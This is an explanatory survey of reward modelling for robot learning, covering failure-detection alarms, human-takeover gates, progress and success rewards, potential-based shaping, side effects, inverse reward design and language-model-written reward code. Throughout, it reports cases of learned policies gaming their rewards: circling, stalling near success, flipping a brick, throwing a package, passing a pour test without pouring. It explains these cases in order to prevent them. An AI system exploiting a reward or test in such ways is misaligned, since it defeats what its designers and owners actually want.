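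*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses separate detectors for current and upcoming failures. One network scores the current camera images for risk. Another predicts the first network's internal representation of the scene after the robot's next few actions, and the same formula scores that prediction. Either detector can raise an alarm. With the policy OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, the first alarm came 45% of the way through a failed rollout using current images alone and 33% of the way through with both detectors, counting missed failures as 100%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.77.

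Liu and colleagues also tested monitors based on the policy's uncertainty about its actions. With another policy, π0, two of these monitors had balanced accuracies of 0.58 and 0.53, close to guessing, and a third reached 0.78. A monitor that flags unfamiliar camera images reached 0.87. So some signals of uncertainty work without a reward, but variation in the proposed actions is often a poor signal.

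### Calling a person when progress stops

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses trends in Robometer's progress score over two windows to decide when a person should take over. The 75-step window catches sudden losses, such as a dropped object, and triggers a takeover if the score has fallen almost continuously and by at least 0.05. The 225-step window triggers a takeover if the score shows no upward trend, as when a robot keeps missing a handle. The person then finishes the task, and the policy trains on the corrections.

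The gate depends on whether progress is rising or falling, so it needs thresholds but no calibrated probability. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using labelled rollouts from four simulated tasks. With thresholds tuned for each task, the gate reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on all four in their detection test. Settings chosen on a single task transferred poorly. Settings chosen jointly on three tasks kept their accuracy on the fourth, on average, but triggered about 7% later than settings tuned for that task.

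Li and colleagues then used one setting tuned in simulation on a real robot. After two rounds of corrections, the robot's unaided success rate had risen on all four tasks.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put marker in cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

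ThriftyDAgger calls for help when a situation looks new or risky, while Diff-DAgger does so when the policy is uncertain about its action. Each figure comes from 20 rollouts, so the 10-point lead in stacking is a difference of only two rollouts. The steady gains across tasks are better evidence than any single comparison.

The researchers also report a "return on human effort", which is the success rate with help available divided by one plus the fraction of rollouts in which a person takes over. This sets a fixed penalty for help, which may not suit the owner. A robot that always hands over and always succeeds scores 0.5, while one that never asks and succeeds 65% of the time scores 0.65. But if each failure costs 20 and each request costs 2, the robot that always asks costs 2 per attempt, and the one that never asks costs an average of 7.

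The gate reacts to failures but does not predict them. A robot may miss the handle for several seconds before the long window triggers, and a person who takes over after a glass has fallen is too late. Li and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the gate where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

### How good the alarms are

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, tested their model's failure detection without training it on the tasks. They used 100 rollouts of seven tasks, in scenes absent from the model's training data. Counting partly completed attempts as failures gave 70 failures and 30 successes. They accepted a rollout if the model's probability of success reached 0.5, and otherwise looked for stretches where the progress score fell.

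The headline result is an average F1 score of 0.81, against 0.74 for RoboReward-4B, another general reward model. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The meaning of an F1 score depends on which class counts as positive. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues define true positives ($TP$) as failures that the detector catches, so $FP$ counts false alarms and $FN$ counts missed failures. A detector that raised the alarm on every rollout would have 70 true positives, 30 false alarms and no misses, for an F1 of 140/170, or 0.82. Robometer's F1 of 0.81 is therefore no better than that of a detector that always raises the alarm.

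The published F1 column is also inconsistent. The figures for Robometer, RoboReward-4B and GPT-5-mini match the stated definition, but those for VLAC (another reward model) and a monitor based on the policy's uncertainty match only if successes are the positive class. The table shows F1 recomputed from the average detection rates, with failures as the positive class for every method.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes cleared | Published F1 | Recomputed F1 | Balanced accuracy |
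|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 77% | 70% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| RoboReward-4B | 69% | 63% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| VLAC | 95% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Policy uncertainty | 0% | 100% | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Constant alarm | 100% | 0% | – | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Robometer is still the best of these detectors by balanced accuracy, on which a detector that always raises an alarm scores only 0.50. But it missed almost a quarter of the failures and raised a false alarm on 30% of the successes. On towel folding it was barely better than chance, catching 54% of the failures and correctly passing 56% of the successes.

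Whether such an alarm is worth having depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the same detection rates held elsewhere, each missed failure cost 20, and each alarm cost 2 for a person to come and put things right. The cost per 100 attempts would be as follows.

| Robot's failure rate | Never ask | Always ask | Ask when Robometer raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,400 | 200 | 448 |
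| 10% | 200 | 200 | 115 |
| 4% | 80 | 200 | 82 |

If 70% of attempts fail, the owner would do better to have someone check every attempt. At a 10% failure rate, the alarm cuts the cost by more than 40%. At 4%, the failure rate in the Mercedes-Benz trials, it saves nothing, because about 29 of every 32 alarms would be false. Avoiding false alarms matters more as a robot becomes more reliable. If Robometer caught the same share of failures but raised a false alarm on only 5% of successes, the cost at a 4% failure rate would fall from 82 to 34.

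## Success, progress, value and preference as forms of reward

In the monitoring tests, Robometer's progress score detected many of the failing rollouts, but its probability of success, computed from the same videos, did little better than guessing. Progress and probability of success measure different things, and a task reward can also take several other forms.

Let $\tau$ be a finished rollout and $g$ the task. Binary success, $S(\tau, g) \in \{0, 1\}$, records only whether the rollout completed the task. A discrete progress score also applies to the finished rollout but has several levels. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses five: 1 means the final scene shows no change relevant to the task, 2 means a small but insufficient change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, 4 means only one minor requirement is unmet, and 5 means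 complete success.

Continuous progress is a number $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1 assigned to each frame $t$. Distance to the goal is the number of steps or seconds the robot still needs, and value is the reward it can expect from now on. If the reward is $-1$ for every step until the task is done, value is the negative of the expected distance in steps. A preference is the probability $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid g)$ that rollout $\tau_1$ does task $g$ better than rollout $\tau_2$.

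The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists models that output the change in progress between two moments and models that write a program to compute the reward. A change in progress is the difference between two values of $\Phi$, and a program could compute any of the forms above.

Suppose opening the middle drawer means sliding it out 20 centimetres. In a clean pull, the gripper reaches the handle after 2 seconds and has closed on it after 4. The drawer is 10 centimetres out at 6 seconds and 20 centimetres out at 8. A second rollout goes the same way for 6 seconds, but then the gripper slips off. At 8 seconds the drawer is still halfway out, with the empty gripper next to the handle. The table shows made-up scores for both rollouts.

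| Form of reward | Clean pull | Lost grip |
|---|---|---|
| Binary success | 1 | 0 |
| Discrete score, 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Continuous progress at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 s | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, then 0.50 or 0.75 |
| Distance to the goal, in seconds | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 8, 6, 4, 2, 4 |
| Value, as a chance of success | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.60 |
| Preference | Preferred | Not preferred |

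Binary success gives the half-open drawer the same 0 as a rollout in which the arm never moved. The discrete score separates the two, although a strict judge might call the half-open drawer "a small but insufficient change" and give it a 2. The value of 0.60 after the slip is based on the assumption that the robot may try again, and it would be 0 if the attempt ended there.

A preference between two rollouts doesn't show how much better one is, or whether either succeeded. If two attempts to open a drawer fail, a judge would prefer the one that leaves it half open to the one that leaves it closed. In describing Robometer, Liang and colleagues note that preferences determine a reward only up to changes that preserve the order. Scores of 0.2 for the closed drawer and 0.3 for the half-open one therefore fit this preference as well as 0.2 and 0.9.

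### Tasks that depend on where things began

Some tasks cannot be judged from a single moment, whichever form the reward takes. Chen and colleagues give the example of moving two objects apart. A final image of two cups 30 centimetres apart shows success if they started 10 centimetres apart, but if they started 50 centimetres apart, the robot has moved them closer together.

This is why Chen and colleagues score a window of frames, $s_{t-H:t}$. If $D$ is the distance between the cups, a hand-written reward could check whether $D(s_t) > D(s_{t-H})$. Their trained model makes a similar comparison without the formula, by checking whether the change in the window matches the change in a human's video. When the robot plans, the window consists of the frames predicted to follow the current image, so it covers the whole planned movement.

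A window works only if it reaches back far enough. If the robot separates the cups in 5 seconds and spends the next 5 withdrawing its arm, the last 3 seconds show two cups standing still. Robometer avoids this by always including the first frame of the rollout along with the current one. This is enough for the cups but not for every task. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that has to pick up and place several objects, where the first and second picks can look nearly identical. To judge the robot's progress, the model has to know how many objects the robot has already placed, but the sampled frames may miss a placement.

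Another solution is to include the history in the state. Klassen's university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a simulated grid in which an agent must collect numbered flags in order. The agent's position doesn't show which flag comes next, so the state also includes the number collected so far. For the cups, the robot could store the starting distance of 10 centimetres. But someone has to know in advance which facts the task will require, and a general-purpose robot keeps getting new tasks. Zhang and colleagues propose that future models keep a compact memory of which subgoals the robot has completed, which remain, and which it has undone.

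### Progress when things go wrong

Progress is easy to define for a clean demonstration. If the recording has $T$ frames and ends when the task is done, frame $t$ gets

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

This labeling works because every frame comes from a successful attempt, and the recording shows how much longer the attempt took. A label of 0.75 means that a quarter of the attempt's time remained.

A progress label calculated by dividing the frame number by the recording's length depends on where the recording stops. If the robot finishes opening a drawer at frame 80 but the recording runs to frame 100, the label at frame 80 is only 0.8. Some operators kept recording after the task was finished, so Robometer checked ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended.

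It also assumes that the work advances at a steady rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that careful alignment can take a long time with little visible change, while completing a subgoal can bring a sudden jump. To address this, *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has people mark the boundaries between subtasks and gives each subtask an equal share of the progress. In a task with four subtasks, aligning the gripper counts for 25% of the progress even if it takes 60% of the time.

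The lost grip is harder to label, because the recording contains no successful ending from which to count backwards. Three reasonable methods give three answers for the scene at 8 seconds:

- The clock gives 1, since this is the last frame.
- The drawer's position gives 0.75, since the drawer was equally far out at 6 seconds in the clean pull.
- The time still needed gives 0.50. The robot needs about 2 seconds to grip the handle again and 2 more to finish the pull, and 4 seconds is half the length of the clean pull.

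Elapsed time clearly gives the wrong answer here, but the other two answers are defensible. The answer based on remaining time also depends on the policy that continues from there, since under a poor policy the robot might never grasp the handle again. So for a failed attempt, estimating how much is left means estimating value.

Retries can make progress labels misleading even when they succeed. Suppose the robot grips the handle again and opens the drawer at 12 seconds. Dividing elapsed time by the new length gives the scene at 6 seconds a label of 0.50, though the same scene got 0.75 in the clean pull. The label then rises to 0.67 at 8 seconds, so the model would learn that losing the grip was progress. Detours can cause the opposite error. If a chair blocks the drawer, the robot has to turn away from the handle to move it, and a measure based on the distance from gripper to handle would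 count this necessary step as a loss.

Developers have found several ways around the problem. Liang and colleagues give unlabelled failures no progress score at all and use them only in preferences, where it is enough to know that a successful demonstration beats a failed attempt. Lee and colleagues score only the final scene, so they never have to say how far along the robot was when its grip slipped. Tan and colleagues train their model on signed changes, which they call hops. For two frames $p$ and $q$ of a demonstration,

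$$\mathcal{H}(s_p, s_q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi(s_q) - \Phi(s_p)}{1 - \Phi(s_p)} & \text{if } q \ge p, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi(s_q) - \Phi(s_p)}{\Phi(s_p)} & \text{if } q < p. \end{cases}$$

A hop expresses a forward move as a fraction of the progress still to be made, and a backward move as a fraction of the progress already made. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 is a hop of $+1/2$, and returning to 0.50 is a hop of $-1/3$. Since each hop lies between $-1$ and 1, accumulating a long series of predicted hops can never take the total below 0 or above 1.

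The backward hops also come from demonstrations, with the later frame presented as the earlier one. This imitates a drawer rolling shut fairly well, because that looks much like a video of a drawer opening, played backwards. But reversing a demonstration of pouring coffee never shows a cup tipping over.

### Rewarding progress without changing the task

Binary success rewards give a learner little information. A robot that has never opened a drawer gets 0 for every attempt, however close it comes. Developers use progress rewards because they give feedback before the task is complete, even though they can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

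Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the rider gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. A robot rewarded for each centimetre the drawer opens, with no penalty for closing it, could likewise keep collecting reward by opening and closing it repeatedly.

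Using the progress score itself as the reward at every step encourages a robot to delay finishing. Suppose a rollout ends on success or after 600 steps. A robot that opens a drawer with progress rising evenly from 0 to 1 over 200 steps collects a total reward of about 100. If it stops at 0.75 and holds the drawer there until time runs out, it collects about 394.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids these problems. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

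$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the original reward at each step. This is potential-based shaping, and a progress score can serve as the potential. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The terms in between cancel, because the robot gains each state's potential on arriving and loses the same amount on leaving. If the process continues indefinitely and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state.

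The same holds for each choice along the way. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues with its policy. Shaping changes it to

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action available in $s$, so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

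The proof does not require the potential to be accurate, so a poor progress score can slow learning but does not change which policy is best. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, and that distance to the goal can approximate it. In a grid where each move gives a reward of $-1$ and goes as intended 80% of the time, a square 8 moves from the goal would get a potential of $-8/0.8 = -10$. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping is closely related to giving the learner those potentials as its initial value estimates.

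Real rollouts end, however, so the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish. Consider two policies for a stiff drawer, with no discounting and a starting potential of 0. A gentle policy always leaves the drawer halfway out, at a potential of 0.75. A forceful one opens it fully 30% of the time and otherwise knocks it shut. They score 0 and 0.30 on binary success alone. Adding the potential of the last state changes the scores to 0.75 and 0.60, so the policy that never fully opens the drawer scores higher. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the remedy that Grzes (2017) proposed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, which is to set the potential of every final state to zero. The scores then return to 0 and 0.30.

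Tan and colleagues analyse a subtler mistake, which is to use the plain increase in progress, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, as the whole reward. This looks almost identical to shaping, and it does penalise lost progress. But without the factor $\gamma$ the terms no longer cancel, and the return becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\bigl[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3) + \cdots\bigr] - \Phi(s_0).$$

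The robot now does best by spending as much time as possible in states with high progress, whether or not it finishes. Suppose progress on opening a drawer is 0.75 and the final pull is risky. The pull succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise the drawer rolls shut for good. Success adds 0.25 and failure takes away 0.75, so the average gain from pulling is $p - 0.75$. Holding still gains 0, so the robot will pull only if $p$ is above 0.75, even though pulling is the only way to open the drawer.

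Tan and colleagues instead add the shaping term to a reward of 1 for completing the task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, holding the drawer at 0.75 gives a reward of $-0.0075$ per step, a discounted total of $-0.75$ if the robot holds it forever. Pulling has an average return of $p - 0.75$, so it is better than holding whenever there is any chance of success.

On three real-robot tasks, their full system reached an average success rate of 85.0%. Without this form of shaping, the rate fell to 41.3% because the robot learned to reach states that were nearly good enough and stay there. In ten simulated tasks, shaped rewards led to about the same final success rate as a reward for completion alone (81.0% against 79.9%), but learning took 395 rollouts instead of 560. This fits the theorem, since shaping should change the speed of learning but not its goal.

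Under this guarantee, shaping also preserves any errors in the completion reward. In this system, the robot gets a reward of 1 when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95, and no person checks whether the task is done. If the model estimates progress at 0.96 when a drawer is jammed, the robot is rewarded for jamming the drawer as if it had completed the task.

### Comparing the forms in simulation

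Lee and colleagues tested which form of learned reward works best on three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation problems: lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. They began with a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning. They also trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to predict the simulator's scores from videos of whole rollouts. One version predicted binary success, another progress as any number from 0 to 1, and a third progress on a scale of 1 to 5.

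The learned progress rewards, one continuous and one discrete, trained policies nearly as well as rewards from the simulator itself. The learned binary reward did markedly worse. Because the two progress rewards performed similarly, Lee and colleagues chose the discrete five-level scale for their dataset, which people can apply more consistently.

The simulator's reward in this comparison was also binary, so a correct yes or no at the end was enough to train a good policy. The learned binary reward must therefore have done worse because of the model's errors. Lee and colleagues conclude that progress is easier for a model to learn than success.

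One likely reason is that progress labels carry more information. A binary label gives 0 both to a nut resting on the edge of the peg and to one still on the table, so the model has to learn what matters from the successes alone. Errors may also do less damage on a graded scale. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 of 100 rollouts and a binary model misclassifies 10% of both successes and failures. On average, it will reward 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures, so about two-thirds of the rewarded rollouts will be failures. If a graded model is usually off by only one level, its errors will mostly favour near misses, which are at least useful to learn from.

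Each version gave a single number at the end of the rollout, so the result does not apply to rewarding progress at every frame, and "continuous" refers only to the scale of that number. The experiment used one vision-language model, one learning algorithm and three random seeds per task, and a more accurate success classifier might close the gap. On a real arm, policies trained on a person's binary verdicts did better than policies trained on the five-level scores of the team's finished reward model.

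The simulator also supplied the progress labels, including those for failed attempts. It could do this because it had access to privileged state and someone had written a progress formula for each task. Outside simulation, a person or another model has to judge how much progress an incomplete attempt made.

The comparison also doesn't show that progress scores are safe to maximise. A final score from 1 to 5 isn't potential-based shaping, because the robot keeps the score it ends with. A policy that always stops just short of success scores 4, while one that succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 3.8$. The Robomimic results showed no such conflict between score and success rate, perhaps because a policy that can bring the nut to the peg is already close to fitting it.

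## Why success is hard to write down

Someone had to write the simulator's progress formulas for the Robomimic tasks, and even experts find such formulas hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

### A reward for one cabinet

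Suppose the cabinet in the Stanford AI Lab's example has a hinged door with a bar handle. An engineer might combine reaching, grasping and opening in one formula:

$$r_t = w_1\, e^{-d_t/10} + w_2\, g_t + w_3\, \frac{\theta_t}{90}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance from the gripper to the handle in centimetres, $g_t$ is 1 while the fingers are closed around the handle and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_t$ is the door's angle in degrees. The first term equals $w_1$ when the gripper is at the handle and 5% of $w_1$ when it is 30 centimetres away.

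The engineer also has to choose the weights. Suppose all three are 1, and the arm can hold the handle only until the door reaches 60 degrees. After that it must let go and push the door from the inside, with the gripper 30 centimetres from the handle. Holding the door at 60 degrees earns $1 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.67$ per step, while a fully open door earns $0.05 + 0 + 1 = 1.05$. The robot therefore gets the most reward by holding the door partly open. Raising $w_3$ to 10 changes the two figures to 8.67 and 10.05, so opening the door fully now earns more. But the handle now matters so little that the robot may prise the door open by its edge.

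Other cabinets need different formulas. A grasp check designed for a bar may never register on a round knob. If the knob has to turn to release a latch, the formula doesn't reward turning it, so the robot will hold the knob and pull on a latched door. On a sliding door, $\theta_t$ stays at 0 however far the door moves.

Careful reward design can prevent some of the ways a robot could collect reward without making progress. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) rewards bringing the fingertips closer to an object, with a weight of 10, and lifting it, with a weight of 40. The first term rewards only the reduction in distance, so the robot gains nothing by staying near the object. The second stops growing at a set height, so lifting the object higher earns no extra reward.

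### A stacking reward that went wrong

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm did not learn the task when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore also rewarded intermediate steps, giving 0.125 when the fingers were near the brick and 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, compared with 1 for the finished stack.

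While the researchers were designing these reward terms, the robot learned to flip the brick over because they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. A point on the underside, for example, rises when the brick turns over, even if the brick never leaves the table. In another case, the robot grasped the brick with a grip unsuitable for stacking. In a third, it held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

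Popov and colleagues found that rewarding only the finished stack was enough, without the intermediate rewards, if training episodes began at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks. This method requires a controller or a person who can already do the task. They also note that measuring the bricks' positions on a real robot would require extra instruments.

### What an instruction leaves unsaid

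A formula can be free of such mistakes and still describe the wrong task. Taken literally, "clear the table" means that the table should end up empty, so a robot could comply by sweeping everything onto the floor. After dinner, the owner probably wants the plates in the dishwasher and the vase left where it is, but if they are about to start a jigsaw puzzle, the vase has to be moved too.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. The right action depends on whether the object is likely to belong to someone. The robot can ask people if they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every item.

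Defining success and failure before training can reduce the ambiguity. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes explicit tests for both, along with the reward. But a person must first describe both conditions to the language model, including the geometry of the task, and so does most of the interpreting.

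### Side effects

People also care about many things besides the task. Suppose a glass stands between the robot and the drawer. Going straight to the drawer takes 180 steps and knocks the glass over, while going around the glass takes 200. If the robot loses one point per step until the drawer is open, the direct route scores −180 and the detour −200. The reward has no penalty for knocking over the glass, so the robot does so to save 20 steps.

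Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect. An engineer who thinks of the glass can add a penalty for knocking it over, but there are too many other things to list, such as electrical sockets and the paint on the walls. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it kept cleaning.

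A more general remedy is to penalise change by subtracting $\lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$ from the reward, where $d$ measures how different the scene is from the way it started. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot would then resist changes made by anyone else. It might, for example, take a cup out of the owner's hand and put it back on the counter. The designer can instead compare the scene with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how $d$ is defined, since a spinning fan could count as constantly changing or as not changing. Opening the drawer is also a change, so $\lambda$ has to be large enough to protect the glass but small enough that the robot still opens the drawer.

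Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising a robot's influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence, called empowerment, depends on how many outcomes the robot can choose between. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit. A robot could also reduce its measured influence by smashing a vase, because it would no longer have the option to smash it later.

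### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants instead of taking it literally. The function is good evidence only in the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the relevant features of a path $\xi$, such as the number of steps and the number of glasses knocked over. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$ while thinking of an environment $\tilde M$, but the weights that express what they really want are $w^*$. The method assumes that

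$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \tilde w, \tilde M\,\big]\Big).$$

A designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they actually want in the environment they have in mind. The number $\beta$ measures how good they are at this. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable true weights from the written ones.

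Suppose the designer tested the drawer reward in a kitchen without glasses. True weights of −50, 0 and +50 for knocking over a glass would all have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't tell from the test which is right. If all three are equally likely, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average reward still takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The direct route could score as low as −230, so the robot takes the detour at −200.

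Inverse Reward Design tested its method on small grid maps. The designer's map contained dirt and grass, but 5% of the test map was lava, which the designer had forgotten about. Even without a lava detector, a robot using the method entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. The method did worse when the reward was based on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

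A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. In a home, where nearly everything is slightly unfamiliar, it might hardly move. The method also assumes that some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward, and it requires the robot to solve planning problems that were manageable only because the maps were small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the best use of the robot's uncertainty will be to ask the designer further questions.

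### How far open is open

Even when people agree on what to measure, they still have to choose a threshold for success. A drawer that is 12 centimetres out may be open enough to remove a whisk but not a mixing bowl. The threshold can also change a robot's measured success rate. A policy that always leaves the drawer 18 centimetres out has a success rate of 100% if the threshold is 15 centimetres and 0% if it is 20.

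The simulated tasks that Ma and colleagues used contain many such decisions. A cabinet counts as open when its position exceeds 0.39 in the simulator's units. A robot that has to push two blocks to their goals scores 1 for both, 0.5 for the left block alone and 0 for the right block alone. The test for pouring water from a kettle into a bucket checks only that the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, so the robot can pass without pouring any water.

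### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of the work of writing reward formulas. Ma and colleagues built one such system, Eureka, on GPT-4.

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. A success test that comes with the task scores the policies.
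4. The language model receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how each term changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.
5. After five rounds, the program keeps the best reward function it has found.

Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and its successors do better. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best reward functions found so far and gives the language model different roles, such as trying new ideas or combining old ones. On the cabinet task, where 1 is a perfect score, the human-written reward scored 0.12, Eureka 0.38 and the new method 1.00. In simulation, then, choosing the terms and weights is increasingly automated.

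These systems still need a success test to choose among the candidates. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) points out that such a test isn't always available and may be no easier to write than the reward itself. Its method instead uses a vision-language model to choose among the trained policies.

A policy can also pass the test without following the instruction. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid was told to push a package to a target. With Eureka's reward it threw the package there, which the benchmark counted as a success. In the paper's own system, a vision-language model uses videos of the policy to score each part of the instruction and explain what went wrong, so that the next version of the reward code can correct it. The resulting policies followed the instructions more closely and succeeded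 about as often.

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, use video in a similar way for styles of walking. In their example, a four-legged robot told to trot drags its hind legs but still earns a high reward for moving forward. People preferred their system's behaviour to that of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, so at the low end they were almost evenly split. Automatic measures also sometimes gave conflicting results. When a simulated robot had to walk sideways like a crab, a video model gave the new system 4.44 out of 5 and an older method 2.72. The older method scored higher, 65% to 48%, on a measure based on when the feet touched the ground, so someone has to decide which of these measures describes a crab walk.

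Most reward code also depends on privileged state, such as the position of the drawer, and Eureka's prompt forbids the language model to use any variable that the simulator does not provide. Short programs that read exact positions can run in thousands of simulations at once, while large reward models that process video need a lot of compute at that scale. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) notes that measuring these quantities on a real robot takes custom-built instruments. Repeatedly revising the reward and retraining a real robot is also impractical, since five rounds of 16 candidates make 80 policies, which would take 80 days at one day of practice each.

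*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this dependence. The system tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target through the camera images. A language model writes a formula for progress based on these points, and an optimiser tunes the formula's numbers to fit five demonstrations. The same formula then worked on a real arm with new object positions, camera angles and objects. But it is only a shaping bonus, added to a yes-or-no success signal that Xu and colleagues assume the robot already receives.

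### Tasks that no reward can express

All these methods assume that a suitable reward function exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks none exists if the reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Suppose a robot has to put away one fork and one spoon in two empty drawers. Either drawer will do for either item, as long as they end up in different drawers. The state records only which item the robot is holding. Let $F_L$ and $F_R$ be the rewards for putting the fork in the left and right drawers, and $S_L$ and $S_R$ those for the spoon. The two correct results earn $F_L + S_R$ and $F_R + S_L$, and the two wrong ones earn $F_L + S_L$ and $F_R + S_R$. But

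$$(F_L + S_R) + (F_R + S_L) = (F_L + S_L) + (F_R + S_R).$$

If both correct results get a reward of 10, the rewards for the two wrong results add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. No choice of the four numbers makes both correct results better than both wrong ones. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and another in which the robot must keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is, but the state is only its position on a grid.

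The usual reply is to add more information to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the result concerns rewards defined on the environment's own states. If the robot's state also records where the first item went, the reward can be 1 for putting the second item in the other drawer. Chen and colleagues' window of past frames provides this kind of memory. Abel and colleagues left history out partly because rewards based on it may be hard to learn, since the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. With ten possible states, for example, there are 100,000 histories of five steps.

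They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even if the environments share the same states and actions. This matters for a robot meant to work in many homes. A reward that also takes the environment as input would avoid the problem, because it could apply a different rule in each.

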